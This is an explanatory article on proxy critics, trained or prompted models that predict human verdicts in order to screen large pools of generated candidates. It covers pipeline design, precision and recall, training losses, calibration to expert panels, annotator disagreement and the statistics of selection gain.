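# Proxy critics: trained models that screen generated candidates before human review

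## What a proxy critic is and what it is asked to do

A proxy critic is a machine-learning model that predicts how particular people would judge a piece of work. Its purpose is to save those people time. Generative models now produce proofs, research ideas, fact-checks, images and reports of software flaws much faster than anyone can review them, and much of that output is not worth reviewing. A critic scores all of it, and people look only at what scores well.

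Researchers in several fields came upon this arrangement and gave it different names, including overgenerate-and-rank, acceptability filtering and fitness prediction. In each case, a *generator* produces *candidates*, any of which might be worth a person's time. The candidates that the critic scores in one round form the *pool*. The critic tries to predict the *reference judgement*, the verdict that a chosen group of people would give after a proper review. The *screen* is the step at which the critic's scores determine which candidates those people see. Somebody has to choose the people first, because a critic that predicts the verdicts of a mathematics journal's referees is a different model from one that predicts the verdicts of hobbyists, even if both score the same proofs.

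### The pipeline

One round runs as follows.

1. The generator fills the pool. Today this usually means sampling a language model many times, though a random process can do the job.
2. The critic gives every candidate a score.
3. Whoever runs the screen either sets a threshold and passes everything above it, or ranks the pool and passes a fixed number from the top. With a threshold, the reviewers' workload swings with the quality of the pool. With a fixed number it stays steady, but weak candidates get through when the pool is poor.
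4. People review what passed and reach their verdicts.
5. The verdicts go back to the critic, as fresh training data or as examples in its prompt.

The feedback in step 5 covers only candidates that the critic scored highly, so it can't correct the critic for wrongly rejecting good ones. To correct those errors, people also have to judge an *audit sample*, a random draw from the pool that includes rejected candidates.

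*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) shows why people generate more candidates than they can use. GPT-3 explained the answers to commonsense questions, and three crowdworkers judged whether each explanation was acceptable. When GPT-3 wrote one explanation per question, always choosing the most likely next word, all three workers accepted 46.3% of the explanations. The researchers then sampled four more per question with some randomness. All three workers accepted only 25.1% of these, but 79.5% of the questions now had at least one explanation that all three accepted. The good explanations were harder to find among the extra samples, and GPT-3 could not pick them out itself, so the researchers trained a filter on the crowdworkers' judgments to do it.

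A screen is worth building when generating candidates is cheap, human judgement is scarce, and the critic costs much less than a person. Image generation meets all three conditions on a large scale. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Step1X-Edit, an image-editing system, generated 20 million candidate edits and kept 1 million after automated filtering, model scoring and human validation. It also reports that ImagenWorld, a benchmark with expert annotators, limited each annotator to 200 samples a week to prevent fatigue. At that rate, one annotator would need about 1,900 years to look at each of the 20 million edits once.

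Scoring an image with a vision-language model takes orders of magnitude more compute than calculating a simple similarity measure, as Wu and colleagues point out, so teams run the simple measures first, then the model on the remaining images, and leave human review for last. When generation uses most of the compute, it can make more sense to generate better candidates and discard fewer. The project behind the image dataset FLUX-Reason-6M, for example, used 15,000 GPU-days and kept 6 million of 8 million images.

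### Counting what a screen gains and loses

Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are good, and the critic passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to people | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Rejected | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Whole pool | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four ratios describe this screen:

- The *base rate* is the share of good candidates in the pool before screening: 20 in 1,000, or 2%.
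- The *pass rate* is the share of the pool that goes on to people: 114 in 1,000, or 11.4%.
- *Precision* is the share of passed candidates that people judge good: 16 in 114, or 14%.
- *Recall* is the share of all the good candidates that the screen passes: 16 in 20, or 80%.

The reviewers therefore read about a ninth of the pool, and the share of good candidates in what they read is seven times as high as in the full pool. Even though the critic rejects nine in ten bad candidates, 86% of what the reviewers read is still bad, because the pool contained so many bad candidates to begin with.

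The general formula makes the dependence plain. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of bad candidates that slip through. Then

pass rate = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)

precision = *rb* / (pass rate)

Dividing the second line by *b* shows that precision is the base rate multiplied by recall over pass rate, here 0.8 / 0.114, or about 7. It also shows that precision depends on the pool as well as the critic. The same critic would have a precision of 67% in a pool with 200 good candidates in 1,000, but only about 1.6% in a pool with 2 in 1,000. A report of high precision therefore means little without the base rate.

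Reviewers can calculate the pass rate and the precision themselves, but not the recall, because nobody reads the 886 rejects to find the 4 good candidates among them. How much those 4 matter depends on the job. Someone who needs a single valid proof loses nothing, but a security team that has to find every serious flaw in a program may have missed the most important one.

### Checkers, judges and reward models

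Several other kinds of automated evaluation look like a proxy critic, and sometimes the same model does more than one of these jobs.

An exact checker applies rules rather than predicting anyone's opinion. Unit tests run a program and compare its output with the output the programmer specified, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof. A reviewer has nothing to overturn on the question the checker settles, but that question is often narrower than the one people care about. A valid proof can establish a trivial theorem, and a program that passes its tests can be impossible to maintain. Where a checker exists, it makes sense to run it and keep the critic for the part of the judgement that no rule captures.

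In AI benchmarking, a judge usually means a model that replaces people altogether, so its score is the final result. The same model could serve as a critic, but people would then review the candidates it lets through. Wu and colleagues report that vision-language models used as judges of generated images typically reach a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.75 with human judges, where 1 would mean the same ordering. That may be good enough for screening, since people will catch the bad images that get through, but in a benchmark the errors go straight into the ranking.

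A reward model supplies the signal for training a generator. Training moves the generator towards whatever the model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. A screen only selects from the generator's output and doesn't change the generator. According to Wu and colleagues, the developers of the image generator LongCat-Image used one model in both ways. They built a detector of AI-generated pictures, used it to remove such pictures from their training data, and later used it as one of four reward models.

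A proxy critic's wrong passes and wrong rejections have different consequences, because a person makes the final decision only on the candidates that pass. In the running example, the reviewer spends some time reading the 98 bad candidates that pass, then rejects them. No one reviews the 886 rejects, which include 4 good candidates, so the critic's prediction is in practice the final decision on all 886.

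### Where the method came from

Language generators were overproducing candidates before they had critics to screen them. Langkilde and Knight (1998), in *Generation that Exploits Corpus-Based Statistical Knowledge*, described Nitrogen, a program that turned abstract meanings into English sentences. Earlier generators needed enormous hand-built stores of grammar to choose the right wording. Nitrogen instead packed every wording its simple rules allowed into a compact network, which could hold trillions of variants, and then picked the most likely path using counts of how often pairs of words occur together in English text. For example, it would generate both "potatoes" and "potatos" and use the counts to choose between them. These counts measured how common a phrase was, and the program had no human judgments of which sentences were good. Word pairs also could not keep distant parts of a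 sentence in agreement.

*SPoT* (Walker, Rambow and Rogati, 2001) introduced human judgement in a telephone system for booking travel. For each turn of the dialogue, a random generator produced up to 20 sentence plans, which were different ways of combining pieces of information into sentences, and a ranker trained on people's ratings chose among them. Two expert judges rated 1,868 plans from 1 to 5, which took about three person-days. On turns kept out of training, the ranker's choices averaged 4.56, compared with 4.82 for the best available plan and 2.76 for a random one.

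The generator could be crude because, for 97% of the turns, the pool contained at least one plan rated 4 or better. When Walker and colleagues had 60 other people judge the outputs, the ranker's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the favourites of the two experts it had learned from, which suggests that it had not just learned those experts' quirks. In live use the system spoke the top-ranked sentence without review, so the ranker worked as a judge by the distinctions above.

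Interactive evolutionary computation came to the same idea because its users got tired. A program proposes a batch of images, tunes or designs, a person rates them, and the program breeds the next batch from the favourites. A person does the rating because nobody can write down a formula for taste. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers and named human fatigue as the field's biggest remaining problem. Users usually tired after 10 or 20 rounds. One remedy was to learn from the ratings a user had already given, predict that user's ratings for 200 new candidates and display only the 10 with the highest predictions, a pass rate of 5%.

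The early results were mixed. Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996), in *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, tried to relieve the human mentors of GenJam, a program that learns to improvise jazz, with a neural network trained on their ratings, and reported that the approach had failed. Johanson and Poli (1998), in *GP-Music*, had more success. Their users could evolve pleasant tunes over 10 generations of 20 tunes each. When a network trained on a user's ratings replaced the user, runs grew to as many as 50 generations of 500. The best tunes from these runs were still pleasant, but in general not as nice as those from runs guided by people. The network both replaced the listener and directed the generator, and nobody checked each generation for problems. That is a plausible reason for the weaker tunes, though the musical material may have had its own limits.

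Takagi also identified reasons why such predictions go wrong. Many of the models predicted that a user would rate a new design much like the most similar design already rated, and they gave every feature equal weight when measuring similarity. But in a drawing of a face, the eyebrows and mouth affect the impression far more than the hair or nose. Users also rate designs relative to others in the same batch, so a 4 from an early round may not mean the same thing as a 4 from a late one. In one project that arranged candidates by predicted rating, the predictions did well in simulation, but a test with human subjects found no significant reduction in fatigue. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues were still comparing ways to predict a user's score in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2006).

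### Human review last, on a large scale

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, now runs a pipeline of this kind in public. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. Since 2025, developers have also been able to enrol AI accounts as writers. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes one that searches the web and X, checks whether there is enough evidence for a note, drafts it, applies quality filters and submits the notes that pass. Before submitting a draft, developers can send it to X's automated evaluator, which acts as a proxy critic for a small part of the reference judgement. According to Engadget's *X will let AI write Community Notes*, the evaluator uses past input from human contributors to assess whether a note is on topic and whether people would see it as abusive.

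The full judgement stays with the raters, and it is not a simple majority. As *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) sets out, the platform's algorithm models the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

*r*<sub>un</sub> = *μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> · *f*<sub>n</sub>

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, *i*<sub>u</sub> is the rater's generosity, and the product at the end measures how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, *i*<sub>n</sub>, is the note's helpfulness score. A note appears under the post only if that score is high enough, which requires approval from people who usually disagree.

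The bottleneck is human rating, as the theory of screening would predict. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 notes by AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, with monthly output rising from 93 to a peak of 8,109. Raters approved 18.0% of them for display, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes. Of the AI notes that reached a verdict, 88.8% were approved. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the AI notes got a verdict. The rest were left waiting, either because too few people had rated them or because their support came from one political side.

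Whether a note is displayed depends partly on how many people look at it, which complicates comparisons between writers. On the posts that Li and Bakker studied, AI notes were displayed less often than human ones, 13.1% against 18.0%, but they also tended to arrive later and had a median of 22 ratings against 51. When the researchers kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes came out slightly ahead, with a mean helpfulness score of 0.21 against 0.18. R Street Institute suggests steering raters towards the writers whose notes most often succeed, which would add another screen, based on a writer's track record rather than a reading of the note. It estimates that this could nearly double the number of corrections that reach users.

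## Training a critic on human judgements

Before a critic can be trained, people must judge a sample of candidates. They may accept or reject each one, rate it on a scale, or choose the better of two. Training then adjusts the model to reduce its *loss*, which measures how far its predictions are from those judgements. Each kind of judgement has its own loss, which determines what the critic's scores mean and how they can be used to screen candidates.

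### Labels and losses

| Verdict | Critic's output | Loss for one verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Probability *p* of acceptance | −ln *p* if accepted, −ln(1 − *p*) if rejected |
| Rating *y* | Predicted rating *s* | (*s* − *y*)² |
| A preferred to B | Scores *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> | −ln *σ*(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) |

Here *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), which turns any number into a probability.

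If the critic gives a candidate an 80% chance of acceptance, the loss is 0.22 when the reviewer accepts it and 1.61 when the reviewer rejects it. When reviewers disagree about a candidate, the average loss is lowest if the predicted probability equals the share who accept it. Ideally, a score of 0.67 means that about two in three reviewers would accept the candidate, so whoever runs the screen can set a threshold on that scale.

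When a critic is trained on ratings, squared loss pulls its prediction towards the average rating. A candidate that all reviewers found mediocre and one that split them between 1 and 5 can both average 3 out of 5, so the critic learns to score them the same.

For pairwise choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every candidate has a hidden strength and that people's choices are noisy reflections of those strengths, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The probability that people prefer A to B is

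*P*(A over B) = *σ*(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)

Suppose the critic scores A at 2 and B at 1. The gap is 1, so the critic gives A a *σ*(1) = 73% chance of winning. The loss is 0.31 if people choose A and 1.31 if they choose B. If the gap were 3, the critic would give A a 95% chance, and the loss would be only 0.05 if people chose A. Pairs that the critic already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have almost no effect on training.

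*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gap between two scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same probabilities as 2 and 1. If people only compared answers to the same question, training does not make a 2 on one question equivalent to a 2 on another. Such a critic can rank the answers to one question, but it needs some accept-or-reject labels before anyone can set a threshold for the whole pool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the model also cannot represent a tie, assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and reduces every quality to one number.

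Annotators for HelpSteer2, a public dataset of chatbot answers, both rated answers and chose between pairs of them, so the two kinds of judgement can be compared fairly directly. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained a range of models on each kind and found that ratings produced much better critics. Some of the difference may come from lost data, since the pairwise version leaves out pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that critics trained as ordinary classifiers were generally better than Bradley-Terry critics at picking the best of several answers.

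The case for comparing pairs is that people struggle to score consistently on an absolute scale. *UniCreative* (2026), a project on creative writing, argues that "8/10" is ambiguous without something fixed to compare it with. Takagi's users had the same trouble and rated each design relative to the others in its batch.

### Scoring heads, prompted judges and written critiques

The most common way to build a trained critic is to take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put a *scoring head* in its place. This small layer turns the model's final internal state into one number. Developers then fine-tune the model on the labels. Scoring a candidate takes little compute because the model does it in a single pass without generating text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, such critics range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters,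 and the larger ones generally perform better on unfamiliar material.

A prompted critic needs no training. Developers give a general-purpose language model a *rubric* (a written list of criteria), perhaps with a few judged examples, and ask for a verdict. Human judgement enters through the rubric's wording and the examples, so a team can start with very few labels, though it still needs some to check whether the critic agrees with the team's reviewers.

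Prompted critics cost more to run. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three of them with two "decision models", which answer rubric questions with probabilities and no text. On nine sets of human-judged work, the prompted critics cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The two kinds also made the same mistakes. When one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the prompted critics gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Running the cheap model first and sending its doubtful cases to an expensive one saved money, but because of these shared mistakes it added at most 2.7 points of accuracy.

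In the remaining design, the model writes a critique before scoring. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), one part of the model critiques the answer, and a scoring head then takes the question, the answer and the critique as input. During training, the scoring head uses reference critiques instead of the model's own, so that poor critiques from early in training don't mislead it.

Critiques help in some settings, but poor ones can lower accuracy. On a creative-writing benchmark, *UniCreative* reports 80.7% agreement with the reference choices for a critic that writes its reasoning first, about 78% for the best scoring-head models and 73.1% for a prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), models that generate text did better than classifiers on mathematical reasoning, where most classifiers scored only about 70%. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added machine-written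 critiques to the training data of a small model whose accuracy on reasoning pairs was 55% without them. Critiques from a strong model, Command R+, raised that to 70%, while critiques from a weak one, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, lowered it to 43%.

*RRC* (2026) found that text-generating critics ranked answers much better than scoring heads did, but lost most of that advantage when their preferences were converted to numerical scores for reinforcement learning. Screening a large pool also requires a score for each candidate, so text-generating critics may lose some of their advantage there too.

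*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of adapting the same four language models to 17 datasets of paired answers. The reference labels were a mixture of human choices, AI choices and benchmark answers. The methods included fine-tuning, rubrics and *reweighting*. In reweighting, the model compares the two answers on up to 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and a simple regression learns from the labels how much each attribute should count. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

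| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Six-criterion rubric | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| Fine-tuned, 256 labels per dataset | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Reweighted, 256 labels per dataset | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuned, all 35,156 labels | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Reweighted, all 35,156 labels | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |

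Fine-tuning on few labels barely helped and made two of the four models worse, but fine-tuning on all the labels was the best method for three of them. The rubric seems to need few labels, but Cao and colleagues used all the training labels to choose its six criteria.

Reweighting works because models mostly judge attributes the same way but weight them differently. Even when two models chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on a small set of contested cases, with 93% agreement on attributes and 58% on the winner. Agreement was lower on some attributes, however. Models that chose different winners agreed only 64% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate, and reweighting can't correct a misjudged fact.

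### Picking one explanation out of five

Wiegreffe and colleagues ran an early and unusually clean test of a trained critic, the filter they built to choose among GPT-3's five explanations per question. They used CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each task, three crowdworkers accepted or rejected each of about 6,200 explanations, giving about 19,000 verdicts per task.

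The researchers fine-tuned T0-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to predict acceptance from the question, its correct answer and the explanation. For training, they counted an explanation as acceptable if two of the three workers accepted it, but for testing they required all three. The table gives the percentage of test questions for which all three workers accepted the chosen explanation.

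| Method of choice | CommonsenseQA | SNLI | SNLI, new annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.6 | 14.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-3's own likelihood | 52.0 | 32.0 | 31.6 |
| Filter that reads only the explanation | 47.3 | 30.9 | 27.8 |
| Full filter | 59.9 | 38.7 | 35.0 |
| Perfect choice | 82.0 | 52.4 | 46.4 |

With perfect choice, the success rate would equal the share of questions that have at least one acceptable explanation. For CommonsenseQA, that share is slightly above the 79.5% in the researchers' earlier count. The filter achieved 57% of the possible improvement over random choice on CommonsenseQA and 64% on SNLI.

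Random choice is a weak baseline, though. GPT-3 nearly always assigned the highest likelihood to the explanation it would have written by default, so the second row shows roughly what users would get without overgenerating. Sampling four more explanations and training a filter improved on that by about 8 points on CommonsenseQA and 7 on SNLI.

The filter given only the explanation tested whether a critic could succeed on style alone. It did far better than chance, which suggests that fluency and grammar account for a good part of what people accept. The full filter, which also checked the explanation against the question, scored 8 to 13 points higher.

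The new annotators had taken no part in the earlier rounds. The filter's result on SNLI dropped from 38.7% to 35.0% with them, but they were also stricter, and the result for perfect choice dropped from 52.4% to 46.4%. The filter achieved 65% of the available improvement, which was as good as before. It had evidently learned something more general than the habits of its original annotators, although both groups were crowdworkers.

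With one randomly chosen human judgement per explanation instead of three, the filter still reached 57.4% on CommonsenseQA and 38.5% on SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues doubted that the difference was worth collecting three times as many judgements.

Crowdworkers also compared GPT-3's explanations with human-written ones from ECQA, an existing set of explanations for CommonsenseQA. They preferred GPT-3's 46% of the time before filtering and 70% after. Agreement between the workers in the second comparison was barely above chance, so the size of the increase is uncertain. On SNLI, filtering hardly changed their preference.

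### Filtering 6.5 million statements

A critic can also clean a corpus far too large for anyone to read. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write 6.5 million statements about the causes and effects of everyday events, such as that a person who starts running gets in shape. People accepted or rejected 10,000 of them, and each statement got only one verdict. The researchers used 8,000 of those labels to train RoBERTa-Large, a small language model by current standards, and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

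They then applied the critic at four levels of strictness and had three people rate samples of what remained, along with a sample of the unfiltered corpus. The unfiltered sample makes it possible to estimate recall, shown in the last column. "Distinct" is the share of statements left after removing those too similar in wording to others.

| Statements kept | Accepted by people | Distinct | Estimated recall |
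|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million (no critic) | 78.5% | 68% | 100% |
| 5.1 million | 88.4% | 72% | 88% |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.0 million | 95.3% | 78% | 56% |
| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 80% | 47% |

Even after the mildest cut, the generated corpus was larger and had a higher acceptance rate than ATOMIC-2020, a comparable corpus written by people, which had 0.6 million statements and an acceptance rate of 86.8%. The strictest cut still left four times as many statements as ATOMIC-2020, but it also removed many good ones. It kept 2.4 million of the roughly 5.1 million good statements in the unfiltered corpus, and about two thirds of what it removed was good. West and colleagues could afford to discard so many because GPT-3 produced statements for about a tenth of a cent each.

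Filtering raised the proportion of distinct statements in the corpus, rather than leaving mostly safe, similar ones. West and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 uses stock sentence structures when it generates nonsense, which makes the nonsense repetitive and easy to recognise. They measured variety by overlap in wording, which would miss ideas repeated in different words.

As in the explanation study, the critic detected more than awkward phrasing. Its average precision, which summarizes precision over all possible thresholds, was 94.0, compared with 79.3 for random scores. Versions given only the event or only the inference scored 86.2 and 81.9, respectively. The full critic could also detect statements whose two halves made sense separately but not together, such as one in which a man can't find his shirt and is therefore wearing it.

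### Small design choices that decide who passes

Criteria that look sensible can have little effect on the ranking. *MetaCurate* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a hand-written filter for choosing which records of AI agents fixing software bugs to use as training data. In a test on 200 records, two of the filter's six criteria gave almost every record the same score, and removing either barely changed the ranking. One of the two was meant to compare the agent's fix with a reference fix, but nobody had given the scoring model a reference fix.

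The rule for combining the scores mattered much more. Suppose one record scores +2, +2 and −2 on three criteria and another scores 0, +1 and 0. The first has the higher average, but it loses under a rule that rejects anything with a −2. Kim and colleagues applied five plausible rules to identical scores and compared the 50 records that each rule ranked highest. Two lists shared between 19.7 and 40.9 records on average, depending on which rules produced them. If people had reviewed only the top 50, changing the rule could have replaced more than half of the records they saw.

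Kim and colleagues then automated the writing of filters. They started from a filter with a single generic criterion and used pairwise comparisons to improve it. Comparing every pair in their pool of 4,286 records would have taken over 9 million judgements, so they had a language model compare pairs from a sample, each in both orders, and kept the 85% of verdicts that didn't depend on the order. Another model then rewrote the filter's criteria, rules and formula until the filter, scoring one record at a time, reproduced those preferences. On unseen records, the final filter ordered 90% of pairs the same way as the model that made the comparisons.

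A coding model trained on this filter's choices solved 64.0% of benchmark problems, compared with 63.3% when the search began from the hand-written six-criterion filter, 63.1% for a separate set of hand-written rules and 61.7% for a random selection. Only the lead over random selection is clearly larger than the variation between repeated tests. A language model also made all the reference judgements, so the experiment shows how to make a filter that uses little compute imitate a judge that uses much more, but not whether either agrees with people.

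Changing the wording of a critic's prompt can change the kind of errors it makes, even when its accuracy is stable. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark answers to difficult exam questions, with the correct answers supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and design choices rarely changed it much. But more detailed prompts cut the share of errors that were wrong passes by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed that share by up to 56.1 points. Wrong passes give reviewers more bad candidates to check, while wrong rejections discard good ones, so two critics with the same accuracy may affect a screen very differently.

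A critic can also rank candidates well but give them inaccurate scores. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities, three experts and a model judge scored the same items. The judge's rankings correlated with the experts' average at 0.78 on one task and 0.63 on the other, but its scores were 24 and 18 points too high. A threshold taken from the experts' scale would therefore be wrong for the judge's scores. Passing a fixed number of the top-ranked candidates would avoid this problem.

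### Calibrating a judge to a panel of experts

The remedy for most of these problems is to test the critic against the people it stands in for and adjust it until it agrees with them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this for AI-written answers about the news. Senior practitioners explain how they assess real answers, and staff turn the interviews into written standards. Two other experts then apply those standards independently, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. If the two agree too little, the standards need rewriting. Once the standards are final, developers adjust only the critic, and they test it on answers they didn't use to adjust it.

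The two experts' agreement on whether an answer was politically neutral was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge matched the settled labels with an F1 of 0.86, a score that combines precision and recall. The experts agreed less on the direction of any political lean, with an alpha of 0.65, and the judge's F1 on this question was 0.79.

In the same paper, the calibrated judge's agreement with the experts at spotting bad sources was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that discounts chance. Two AI coding agents that wrote their own rubrics reached 0.03 and 0.30. The gap probably overstates the value of expert reasoning itself, because the definition of a bad source came from the experts' own categories, which the agents had never seen, and the agents had no labelled answers and only one round of revision. At rating the sourcing of whole answers,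 even the calibrated judge had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts.

Simpler calibration can also help. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used a model to judge suggestions for improving user interfaces, and found it too generous. Adding a sentence that asked for conservative judgements raised its kappa with the human majority from 0.40 to 0.48, and replacing the model with a newer one gave 0.59. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), judges came closer to carefully made reference labels when they were given human judgements of another answer to the same prompt.

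Agreement among models is no substitute for human labels. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) identified the rubric clauses on which five model judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them for clarity, without consulting any human verdicts. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

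### How far disagreement limits a critic

If two-thirds of reviewers would accept a candidate, no critic can predict a randomly chosen reviewer's verdict on it more than 67% of the time. Agreement among the crowdworkers whose labels trained the explanation filter was low, with an alpha of 0.34 on CommonsenseQA and 0.39 on SNLI, so many of those labels could easily have been different with other workers.

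Automated judges do worst on material that people disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models' labels differed from human coders' labels mostly on texts where the coders disagreed among themselves, and that the models' labels also differed more from one another on those texts. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the judge performed better where human agreement was higher.

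A judge can agree with the average of several experts' ratings more closely than the experts agree with each other, because averaging cancels out some of each person's quirks. Researchers often treat agreement between experts as the upper limit for a judge. *FUSE* argues that this limit applies to matching the experts' consensus, and the study of interface suggestions takes its experts' kappa of 0.724 as the most a judge could reach. Rao and Callison-Burch had six sets of work with several raters each. On four of them, a group of four automated judges agreed with the raters' average more closely than individual raters agreed with the average of their colleagues. On learners' essays, though, the judges did far worse than the raters, 0.18 against 0.50.

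A critic's measured performance depends on whose judgements it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which LLM judges agreed with medical experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases agreed with the majority in only 51%. *Whose Gold?* (2026) also found large differences in how annotator groups labelled individual items.

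Training data can hide disagreement between reviewers. When a senior expert settles each dispute, as at Forum AI, the critic receives a single label and no sign that the candidate was contested. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to mark ambiguous cases. With the accept-or-reject loss, keeping every reviewer's verdict would achieve something similar. The critic could then learn which candidates divide people, and the screen could send those to several reviewers.

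## How much human work a screen saves

The benefit of a screen depends on how closely the critic's scores follow the reference judgement and on how few candidates the screen passes. If the scores and judgements both have normal distributions (bell curves), a short formula gives the benefit.

### The gain from selection

Put the critic's score *s* and the reference judgement *y* on scales where the pool averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. Let *r* be the correlation between them. (In the earlier formula for precision, *r* meant recall.) If the two are jointly normal, then

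*y* = *rs* + √(1 − *r*²) *e*

where *e* is everything about the candidate's quality that the score misses. It averages 0 and has no relation to *s*.

Now pass only the candidates with scores above a threshold *z*. Their average score is *i*, the mean of the selected tail of the bell curve. Because *e* still averages 0 among them, their average reference judgement is

gain = *r* × *i*, where *i* = *φ*(*z*) / pass rate

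and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at the threshold. To pass 10% of the pool, the threshold has to be 1.28. The curve is 0.175 high there, so *i* is about 1.75. With *r* = 0.5, the passed candidates are on average 0.88 standard deviations better than the pool.

| Pass rate | *i* | Gain with *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
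| 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | 1.68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.96 | 1.98 |

A perfect critic would have *r* = 1 and gain *i*, so *r* is also the share of the possible gain that a critic achieves. The gain is measured in standard deviations of the pool, so even an excellent critic adds little when the candidates are about equally good.

The table also shows that each expansion of the pool adds less than the one before. If people always review 10 candidates, expanding the pool from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.46 to the gain, expanding it to 10,000 adds another 0.35, and expanding it to 100,000 adds another 0.30. Very high scores become rare so quickly that *i* grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the pool size. To double the gain from passing 1 in 10, the screen would have to pass about 1 in 1,700.

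Improving the critic can be a better use of resources than enlarging the pool. At a pass rate of 1 in 100, raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 has the same effect as making the pool five and a half times larger. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) recommend pursuing the slow gains from a larger pool only when samples take few resources to generate. These estimates also depend on the normal model, which can fail under strong selection, when the highest scores may belong to bad candidates.

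### Accept-or-reject decisions

Long before AI developers faced the same problem, employers wanted to know how many of the people they hired using a test would turn out to be satisfactory. Taylor and Russell (1939) published tables that answered this in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests in Selection*. As O'Reilly's *Appendix A. The Taylor-Russell Tables* explains, a reader looks up the share of satisfactory employees without the test (the base rate), the share of applicants hired (the pass rate) and the test's correlation with performance. The table gives the share of satisfactory employees among those hired (the precision). If the base rate is 5% and the correlation is 0, the precision is 5% no matter how selective the employer is.

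The same calculation works for the running example, in which 20 of 1,000 candidates are good and people review 114. We assume that quality is normally distributed and that the top 2% count as good.

| *r* | Good candidates passed, of 20 | Precision | Reviews per good find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.0% | 50 |
| 0.25 | 5.4 | 4.7% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 8.8% | 11 |
| 0.75 | 16.1 | 14.1% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1% | 6 |

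The critic in the running example passes 16 good candidates, so its correlation (*r*) with the reference judgement must be about 0.75, which is strong. At the same pass rate, a critic with *r* = 0.5 would reject half of the good candidates but still cut the reviews per good find from 50 to 11. Even *r* = 0.25 would more than halve the reviews per good find, so a critic that looks poor by the usual standards can save a lot of work when good candidates are rare.

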